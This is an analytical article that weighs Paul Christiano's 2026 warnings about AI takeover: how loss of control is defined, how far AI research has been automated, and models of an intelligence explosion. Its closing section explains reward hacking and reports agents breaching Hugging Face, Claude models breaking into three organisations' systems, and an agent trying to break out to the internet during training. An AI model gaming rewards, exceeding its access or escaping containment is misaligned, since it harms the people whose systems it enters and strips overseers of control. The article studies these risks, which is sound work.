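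Permanent loss of control is at least as likely as human extinction caused by AI systems that have escaped control, because it also includes futures in which people survive. So one person's estimate for loss of control can be much higher than another's estimate for extinction without the two disagreeing.

Christiano's warning that "most people could die" applies only if people build superintelligence without better alignment and then lose control of it. He expects that they would lose control in that case. Mint left both conditions out of its headline, which describes him as warning that AI could "kill" most people, although the article quotes his sentences in full.

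"Expect" is a prediction, whereas "could" is compatible with almost any probability, and Christiano gave percentages only for loss of control. Suppose two readers both accept a 10% chance of permanent loss of control. If one thinks most people would die in 10% of such cases and the other thinks 90%, they put the chance of mass death at 1% and 9%. They can't use Christiano's September statement to decide between these figures.

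He was somewhat clearer in November, when he said it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover, or shortly afterwards if people could not keep their environment habitable. That is firmer than "could", although "many" may be far fewer than "most". He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. To be a more likely cause than cancer or heart disease, such accidents would have to be both likely and very deadly, so he presumably thinks loss of control would lead to death fairly often, though he still gave no figure.

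### Whether the term is too vague to assess

Stix and colleagues found no shared definition of loss of control that officials could act on. They worry that repeated alarms over minor incidents will lead people to dismiss serious ones. For example, the definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which would seem to cover a customer service chatbot that gives out recipes.

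Companies have promised to assess loss of control under the EU code, and California law requires them to report it when someone is hurt. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither the code nor the law defines the term completely enough for consistent oversight. It proposes a narrower definition for AI that companies use internally, under which they lose control when they can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes AI makes. An auditor could check much of that. But a company could fail this test and recover within days, so passing or failing it wouldn't show whether Christiano is right.

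The objection is strong against an unqualified warning of "loss of control" but weaker against "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", because the definitions disagree mostly about minor and temporary failures, which the two adjectives exclude. If AI systems had killed most people and no government could stop them, the term would clearly apply. The cases of the benevolent ruler and the slow slide into dependence remain disputable, and two people who give the same probability for Christiano's event may be counting them differently.

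## Whether AI research could be fully automated within months or a few years

Christiano's argument starts from a forecast that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. Most of the published figures do not measure how close they are to this, although AI systems already do so much of the work at the leading companies that full automation can look nearly complete.

### What would count as full automation

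AI research would be fully automated if progress no longer needed human researchers. As a rough test, suppose a company sent its whole research staff home for a year. If its models kept improving about as fast as before, AI would be doing all the research, even if a few managers stayed to watch and could stop the work.

AI wouldn't have to match people at everything to pass this test. In an MIT Technology Review interview, Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Pachocki did not expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" by 2028, but he thought they could still be transformative.

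A company can fail the test while AI writes most of its code, because people may still decide what the code is for and whether it worked. AI can lead some projects while people lead the rest. It can also make every researcher twice as fast without replacing any of them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has a scale that helps separate these cases. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no people are involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, work out what to do, test a solution and put it into use.

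Anthropic applied the scale to its own work records, including Slack messages, and published the results on 17 September. Its model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5. The 26% is therefore the share of work that AI leads under supervision, not a measure of how close Anthropic is to doing without researchers.

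The work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose AI did 90% of a project instantly and people did the other 10% at their old pace. The project would go ten times as fast, and no improvement in how the AI did its share could make it faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it is the main reason to distinguish automating nearly all of AI research from automating all of it.

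### OpenAI's 18-month prediction

The 18 months that Christiano cited for full automation end in March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have what it calls an automated AI researcher. But OpenAI's 6 September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes a system that works "under human supervision".

In October 2025 OpenAI was aiming to build a system that could do research entirely on its own by March 2028, according to Tokenfeed's *OpenAI discovers humans are in fact worth keeping around*. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki replaced this goal with people and machines working in "tandem", partly because they thought automating everything would be dangerous.

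Christiano's wording seems closer to the older goal. There may be no conflict, since he was writing about what the systems could do, and a company can supervise a system that doesn't need supervision. OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards a target but gave no probability of reaching it, so calling its statement a "prediction" slightly overstates it.

### How much of a research project AI can do

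People still choose nearly all of the questions that AI research projects pursue. OpenAI sorted the text that its researchers' agents produced into types of work. Every type had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, also describes large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

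AI can be very good at designing experiments once someone has set the question. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The work was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

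Researchers also make many small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had chosen badly and gone on a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The models seem useful for catching mistakes, but a lab couldn't yet let them make these decisions on their own.

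By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

AI also does much of the work of running experiments, including fixing technical faults. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company says this would normally take two to three days. At OpenAI, attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with technical trouble, and one team stopped holding them. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make some training code run faster. Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3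 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

People still judge most results. At OpenAI, they decide which findings to pursue and whether to scale up a system. Anthropic's automated reviewer reads proposed code changes, and the company estimates that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. But human review has become a bottleneck there, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

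OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday is weak evidence of how well these steps fit together, because it counts running time, even when an agent works all night and fails. Spending is a similar measure. Willison noticed that agent use by OpenAI's median researcher rose from about $150 to roughly $600 a day over the summer, and guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

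How often the agents needed help is more informative. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI calls the system a "research intern", meaning that it can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that often needs help with a day's work is useful, but it isn't ready to run a lab on its own.

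Anthropic's success rate on its most open-ended tasks was 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Only sessions that needed no corrections counted as successes, which makes the result sound better than OpenAI's. The two results are hard to compare because a copy of Claude graded Anthropic's sessions and the companies sorted their tasks differently.

### Longer tasks and faster progress

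METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task they can finish. It estimates how long each task would take a person, gives the tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person would need. The main figure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always much shorter, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains.

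The 50% horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model released a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It used to double every seven months, but recently it has doubled about every four months. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

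If the horizon kept doubling every four months from 16 hours in April 2026, it would reach about 860 hours by March 2028, or about five months of full-time work. Many research projects are shorter than that, so 18 months isn't an absurd guess. But the calculation assumes that the trend holds for two more years, and a model fails half the tasks at its 50% horizon.

METR has also tried to measure how much AI speeds up research as a whole. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

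thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings at length. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Staff told the team that AI helped mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

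Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The acceleration still surprised people who follow the subject closely. thezvi reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

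Employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress, but the employees may be overestimating. In May, METR (2026) judged an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Amdahl's law may explain the rest of the gap, if staff do some tasks 12 times as fast but still have to wait for others.

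Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarised one of them as that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". This is a fairly direct statement that Anthropic had not reached full automation by the autumn. But METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

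### Mathematics as a sign of research ability

Two days after OpenAI announced its research intern, it revealed that an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, Axios reported. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.

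Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to start automating AI research, as it has already started to automate mathematics, and to bring much faster gains within a year or two. The proof counts against the idea that AI can only do routine work, because it required something experts had failed to find for decades.

The Navier–Stokes result is strong evidence that AI can solve hard problems but weak evidence that it can choose them, because people had posed this one long ago and attached a million-dollar prize to it. Results in AI research are also harder to check. A computer can check a proof, whereas a new training method may look good on small models and then fail on large ones, and testing it at full size can tie up a large share of a company's computers for weeks. Even the approach to Navier–Stokes may have come partly from people.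 The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

### When it might happen

In September, Christiano gave a range of several months to several years. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He expects superintelligence to come from automated research, so he presumably thinks full automation within a year is at least that likely under the same condition.

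Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind, gave forecasts that autumn for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that Hassabis expected it within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which would surely include the ability to do AI research, so his forecast implies full automation by about 2029. Legg gave a provisional estimate of a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). His estimate has limited relevance to automating AI research, because minimal AGI is roughly AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can, and those don't include AI research.

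Other forecasts vary widely. Geoffrey Irving, who was cautious in September, thought in June that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's summary of a podcast interview. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's automation figures and got near-full automation by the end of 2027, though this rests on a few months of data from one company. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a discussion between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gave a probability of over 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Erdil gave it about 20%. Erdil's median date for "full automation" is 2040, but he probably means automation of work in general.

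The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers a broader milestone than the automation of AI research, namely AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming the milestone comes this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047. These dates seem to contradict most of the above, but AI could take over AI research decades before it outdid the best judges and psychotherapists. The panel also answered in April and May, before the summer's results.

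Some disagreement remains. Anyone who expects automated research to produce superintelligence quickly should expect the broader milestone soon afterwards. So the typical panellist must doubt either that AI research will be fully automated soon or that the broader milestone would follow so quickly.

The lower end of Christiano's range looks hard to reach from the state of AI in autumn 2026, since AI would have to go from assisting researchers to choosing their research questions within months. The upper end is much easier to defend, because it mostly requires AI's judgement to keep improving and the trends of the past two years to continue.

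### Reasons for doubt

Most of the evidence comes from work that is easy to score. Metavert notes that METR's tasks focus on software engineering because it has clear criteria for success. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers only "well-specified tasks", while research is often hard because nobody has specified the task.

Anthropic replies that brilliant ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI could do most of the work even without good research taste. This is a good argument for further acceleration, but not for full automation, because someone would still have to supply the taste. To argue for full automation, Anthropic has to argue that models will acquire taste as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. The rise from 51% to 64% on the next-step test is some evidence for this, but the 20% result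 is a reason not to rely heavily on it.

Another objection is that extra code has not led to a matching number of finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If AI companies are like other software companies, their figures for code and agent hours could be almost irrelevant to whether AI research is close to full automation.

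METR's assessment is the best answer because it measures how quickly the finished models improve. By that measure, the pace had roughly doubled, which is a large gain but much smaller than the eightfold rise in code. The study of programmers is good evidence that human bottlenecks cancel out most of what AI adds. It can't show what would happen under full automation, when AI would take over those bottlenecks too.

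Some people who use AI at work see no sign that it could soon automate AI research. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, quotes one such reader, who uses it every day. Patel agrees that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. Peter Wildeford points out, in a post that thezvi quotes, that the companies have stronger models than the public does and run them with far more computing power. Outsiders' own experience may therefore be a poor guide to what happens inside the companies, but outsiders also have to take much of the evidence on trust.

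The companies gain from looking close to a breakthrough. OpenAI reused its 3.1 agent-workdays figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay about its business. Gear Live (2026) complained that for the research intern the company "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade". That is a fair reason to distrust the research intern label, but a weaker reason to distrust the whole report, in which OpenAI also disclosed how often its agents needed help and warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its figures. METR, which is independent of Anthropic, also found substantial acceleration at Anthropic. But nobody outside can fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence, saying it could help other developers go faster.

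## Whether automated research would set off an intelligence explosion

Full automation of AI research would not by itself produce an intelligence explosion. Progress could jump to a faster pace and stay there, or jump and then slow as good ideas ran out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion does not necessarily follow when machines can design better machines. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. Christiano claimed only that the loop of AI improving AI might be strong enough to cause an explosion, on evidence he called "very uncertain".

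### The loop and the standard model

Christiano described a loop in which better methods yield more and better AI researchers. This loop depends on improvements in software, meaning the algorithms, training methods, data and code that determine how much a given set of chips can do. It could be fast because AI researchers can use a software improvement almost at once, while a better chip takes years to reach a data centre.

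*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Pachocki and Hinton, estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands the companies now employ.

Ideas also get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026).

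Economists usually weigh these two forces with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of S = k × L^a × S^(−b)

Here S is the level of software, L is the amount of research effort and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. The exponent b measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better.

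While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(a−b). Progress speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if a is smaller.

If a − b is 0.1, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. If a − b is 0.5, each takes about 71% as long. If it is −0.1, each takes about 107% as long, so the growth rate falls and there is no explosion.

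When doublings keep getting shorter, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. At 0.1, all of them together would take about 15 times as long as the first one, and at 0.5 about 3.4 times as long. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical infinity. Real software must hit some limit first, but Christiano's argument requires only that *a* stay above *b* long enough to reach superintelligence.

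### Nine years of progress in six months

The Transformer dates from June 2017, so Christiano compares the six months after full automation with about nine years of algorithmic progress. Researchers usually measure such progress by how much less computing power a new method needs to match an older model's performance.

The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect vary widely. In one, pretraining becomes three times as efficient each year, so the same result needs a third of the computing power it needed a year earlier. Two others cover the whole training process. One of these is 3.5-fold a year, and the other, the most recent, is tenfold. A fourth estimate is that pretraining methods improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

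At a rate of threefold a year, software has improved roughly 26,000-fold since the Transformer, which is between 14 and 15 doublings. Fitting that gain into six months would require a doubling every 12 or 13 days, compared with about every seven and a half months at the current rate.

The growth model shows how fast research would already have to be going at the moment of full automation for Christiano's figure to come true:

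| a − b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the first doubling | Starting pace compared with threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 54 days | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 93% | 19 days | 12 times |
| 0 | 100% | 12 days | 18 times |
| −0.1 | 107% | 7 days | 31 times |

The claim depends at least as much on the initial jump in pace when AI takes over research as on the feedback loop that follows. If the jump is large enough, the claim could come true even while progress is slowing down.

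If millions of AI researchers replaced thousands of people, research effort would rise about a thousandfold, which in this model multiplies the pace by 1,000^a. With a at 0.4, that is a factor of about 16, enough for the row in which a − b is 0.1. By this estimate Christiano's figure isn't unreasonably high, but the estimate assumes that research needs only researchers and that the whole increase comes at once. AI already does much of the work, so part of the increase will have happened before full automation.

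Chan and colleagues calculate a much slower explosion, in which the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if the returns to research stayed as high as recent estimates and no other bottleneck appeared. Christiano's figure requires an average of about 18 times today's pace during the first six months. The difference seems to come mostly from the jump in Christiano's figure, since Chan and colleagues start from today's pace.

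Training time is another difficulty for the six-month figure. A large training run can take three months or more, so at most two would fit back to back in six months. Most of the 14 or 15 doublings would have to come from shorter runs or from repeatedly improving an existing model. Companies already do both, but nobody has shown that either could produce that much of the progress. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms would shorten training runs. Shorter runs would help more later in an explosion than at the start.

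### Do the returns outrun the difficulty?

Researchers estimate the ratio a/b, which they call r, from the historical record. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort keeps growing, the extra effort must be only offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. An r above 1 means a is larger than b.

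Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, and Chan and colleagues base their calculation on these. Eth and Davidson had also concluded that software was probably improving faster than the effort behind it was growing. These findings are the best evidence for Christiano's premise, but the data are limited and come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

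The value of r depends heavily on the growth rates used to calculate it. Cunningham and colleagues cite annual growth of two- to threefold in the staff of leading companies and about 3.3-fold in the number of AI chips. If total effort grew 2.5-fold a year, r would be 0.4 if algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, 1.2 if they improved threefold, and 2.5 if they improved tenfold. All three rates of algorithmic improvement are among the published estimates, although the lowest covers only the pretraining of small models.

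Estimates of r may also be too high, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. When a company discovers such a method and then buys more chips, part of the measured gain in software comes from the chips, and the number of chips would hardly grow during a rapid explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company finds its 2026 methods three times as efficient as its 2025 methods at 2026 scale, but would find them only 2.5 times as efficient at 2025 scale.

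Davidson considers the bias small, because he guesses that companies compare their methods every few months and computing power doesn't grow much in between. But a correction from 3 to 2.5 would lower r by about a sixth. That would lower an estimate of 1.2 to almost exactly 1, where progress neither speeds up nor slows down, and an estimate of 1.9 to about 1.6, where progress still speeds up.

The values of a and b can also change. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which training depends on two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Progress accelerates until that process costs almost nothing, then stalls because the other accounts for nearly all the cost. Some software also has an obvious limit. Code that already gets half the theoretical performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast.

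### How strong the loop was in autumn 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the loop as it ran in 2026, when people still did part of the work. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of their own productivity gains imply about 9% per point since coding agents launched, though the figure has been rising.

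In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam explains Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model can finish. At the 15% threshold, every doubling of task length would double research productivity. At 9%, it raises productivity by a little over half.

Naam is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham's figures suggest that less than a doubling would be enough. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts it would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

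A feedback loop that is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion in 2026 could still become strong enough once research is fully automated. People are the slowest-growing part of the loop, so removing them should strengthen it. Chan and colleagues' finding that an explosion is plausible is therefore consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that none has begun.

Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the people who made the September calculation, also co-wrote METR's November assessment of Anthropic, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. METR's finding that the pace had doubled changed Christiano's views substantially. He stressed that the doubling happened despite diminishing returns and limited computing power.

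He was right that neither had stopped progress so far. But in the growth model, the pace rises whenever AI adds to research effort, whether or not a is larger than b. A pace that kept rising after AI had taken over all the work would be much stronger evidence of an explosion.

### The computing bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training a model. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and no more chips, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as before.

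Whether this matters depends on how well clever researchers can make up for scarce experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another. Suppose researchers and chips start equally important, and the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same. Research output rises about 266-fold if the elasticity is 2, and about 32-fold if it is 1. If it is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and even a millionfold increase in researchers would add almost nothing more.

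So a low elasticity would remove most of the initial jump on which Christiano's six-month figure depends, and probably the explosion too.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power from changes in the relative price of the two, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model gave an elasticity above 1, meaning the two are substitutes. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the size of the best models, the same data gave an elasticity below 1, meaning the two are complements.

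The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test on a small model shows what will happen in a large one, better algorithms let the same chips run a growing number of useful tests. Eth and Davidson rely on this argument. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but may learn little from small tests about methods that help only at large scale. The Transformer is one of these methods, according to the notes to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), and a thousand AI researchers with very little compute for experiments might have discarded it.

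METR found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic, including in computing power for experiments and training. But thezvi reports that the METR team's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more details. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version. The finding concerns a company whose supply of chips is growing, but the bottleneck would matter most if software began advancing much faster than the chip supply.

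Over several years the supply of chips would grow, because better AI earns money that companies can spend on more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this second feedback loop. In a simple simulation, fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. So even if limits on computing power ruled out a six-month explosion, a slower one might follow.

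Christiano's phrase "very uncertain" describes all this fairly. The evidence on diminishing returns somewhat favours an explosion, so his "might be strong enough" is if anything a little cautious. He also wrote that the evidence "suggests" the loop might overcome the computing power bottleneck, which seems too strong, since the main empirical study supports both answers. The claim about six months is harder to defend than either of these. It requires a large initial jump, experiments that use little computing power, and short training runs, all together, so it looks closer to the fast end of the possible outcomes than to the middle.

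### What became of slow takeoff

Christiano used to be the best-known defender of "slow takeoff". His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defined this as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. That is slow only compared with a sudden explosion. He also argued that AI that was mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that was great at it, so people should expect a lot of acceleration before the most dramatic part.

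AI has sped up AI research without yet taking it over, which is more or less the mediocre stage Christiano described in his old essay. He could fairly say that only his timing was wrong. He told Patel in November that the most obvious way he had been wrong was that things had gone much faster than he anticipated.

But the near-term scenario Christiano warns about would be a fast takeoff by his own 2018 definition. Doubling world output in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy has been growing at about 3%. If AI systems surpass people at almost everything in 2027 or 2028, and output then soars, a four-year doubling won't have had time to finish first.

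The change probably comes from the order in which AI takes over different jobs. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is almost entirely digital, success is often easy to measure, and the companies know their own work best. Software could then advance quickly inside a few data centres while the economic statistics looked almost normal. In 2018 it was natural to assume that AI able to transform AI research would transform the rest of the economy at about the same time.

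Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives another reason to expect an abrupt change. He calls the steps that AI cannot do weak links and expects large gains only after the vast majority of them have been automated, much as Amdahl's law implies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a similar idea into a model of AI research by treating research tasks as complements. More efficient AI can put more effort into tasks that AI can already do, but only more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that need a person. If that is right, the feedback loop from automated research could look weak for a long time, then strengthen quickly once few tasks still need a person.

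Christiano hasn't ruled out the slower path, since he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three. But he seems to have lost confidence that the world would get several years of visible economic upheaval as a warning.

### From fast progress to superintelligence

Christiano expected superintelligence to follow if software improved 26,000-fold in six months, but he didn't argue for this step separately. The obvious evidence for it is the past nine years, when a comparable gain in software helped take language models from translating sentences to solving a Millennium Prize problem. But the companies were also training on vastly more chips by the end of those years, whereas an explosion in software alone would have to produce similar progress on roughly the same chips.

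The gains might also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the world. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could become superhuman at making training cheaper, and at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It would still fall short of superintelligence if it improved slowly at judgement, negotiation or biology. Chan and colleagues note that in biology, for example, AI may have to learn from experiments that are slow, costly or hard to interpret.

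Davidson disagrees, arguing on Forethought's podcast that neither a shortage of data nor AI that excels only in the lab would stop an explosion. Christiano evidently expects broad gains too. In his November lectures, he and Wiblin describe a possible near future with billions of agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. Progress in 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because models have improved fastest at mathematics and programming, as the sceptics would predict, but have also improved at many other things.

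Software progress might also hit a ceiling too early for an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites François Chollet, a long-standing critic, who argues that basic constraints or diminishing returns prevent the sudden arrival of systems beyond human control. Nobody knows where the ceiling is. One estimate, which extrapolates a rule about the best balance between a model's size and its training data, implies that an ideal brain could be as small as a honeybee's if it learned for a million years. James Tillman of Forethought doubts that estimate. But Christiano's argument only requires the ceiling to be somewhere above the level of the best human researchers.

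The Korea Times accepts that AI may become very intelligent but argues that intelligence is not enough. Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while 80% went on plants to make uranium and plutonium. To cure cancer or build a weapon, a superintelligence would likewise have to wait for laboratories and factories. This is a good objection to the idea that an intelligence explosion would transform the physical world in a few weeks. It is a weaker objection to the claim that superintelligence would arise, because software can be improved without producing materials like uranium.

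*AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known case for expecting AI's effects to spread slowly, doesn't settle the question either. A 2026 keynote defending that view, *What will be left for us to work on?*, says it holds unless there is some future discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

Slow feedback from the physical world would also delay the benefits of superintelligence more than some of the dangers. Jones points out that weak links hold back growth because every link has to improve, but breaking a single link can do great damage. An AI system superhuman only at software could already help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

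## Whether agents trained for reward would work against human control

Christiano thought that training AI systems for reward could make them work against people, and in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* he cited "recent incidents" as evidence. He didn't name them, but he probably meant the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and perhaps also the break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models into the systems of three organisations, which Anthropic disclosed later that month.

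### How training could produce the problem

In reinforcement learning, a model usually attempts the same task many times, and training strengthens the choices in attempts that score above average and weakens those in the rest. Only the scores count, so training also strengthens cheating that raises the score without being noticed. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

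Impossible tasks make this much worse. Suppose a model attempts an impossible task 100 times. Ninety-nine honest attempts score 0, and one attempt that copies the answer scores 1. The average score is 0.01. The attempt that cheated is 0.99 above average and each honest attempt is 0.01 below, so the model can only learn to cheat from this task.

A large training run will inevitably include some tasks that developers have made impossible by accident. OpenAI describes a run in May 2026 in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried and failed to break out to the internet.

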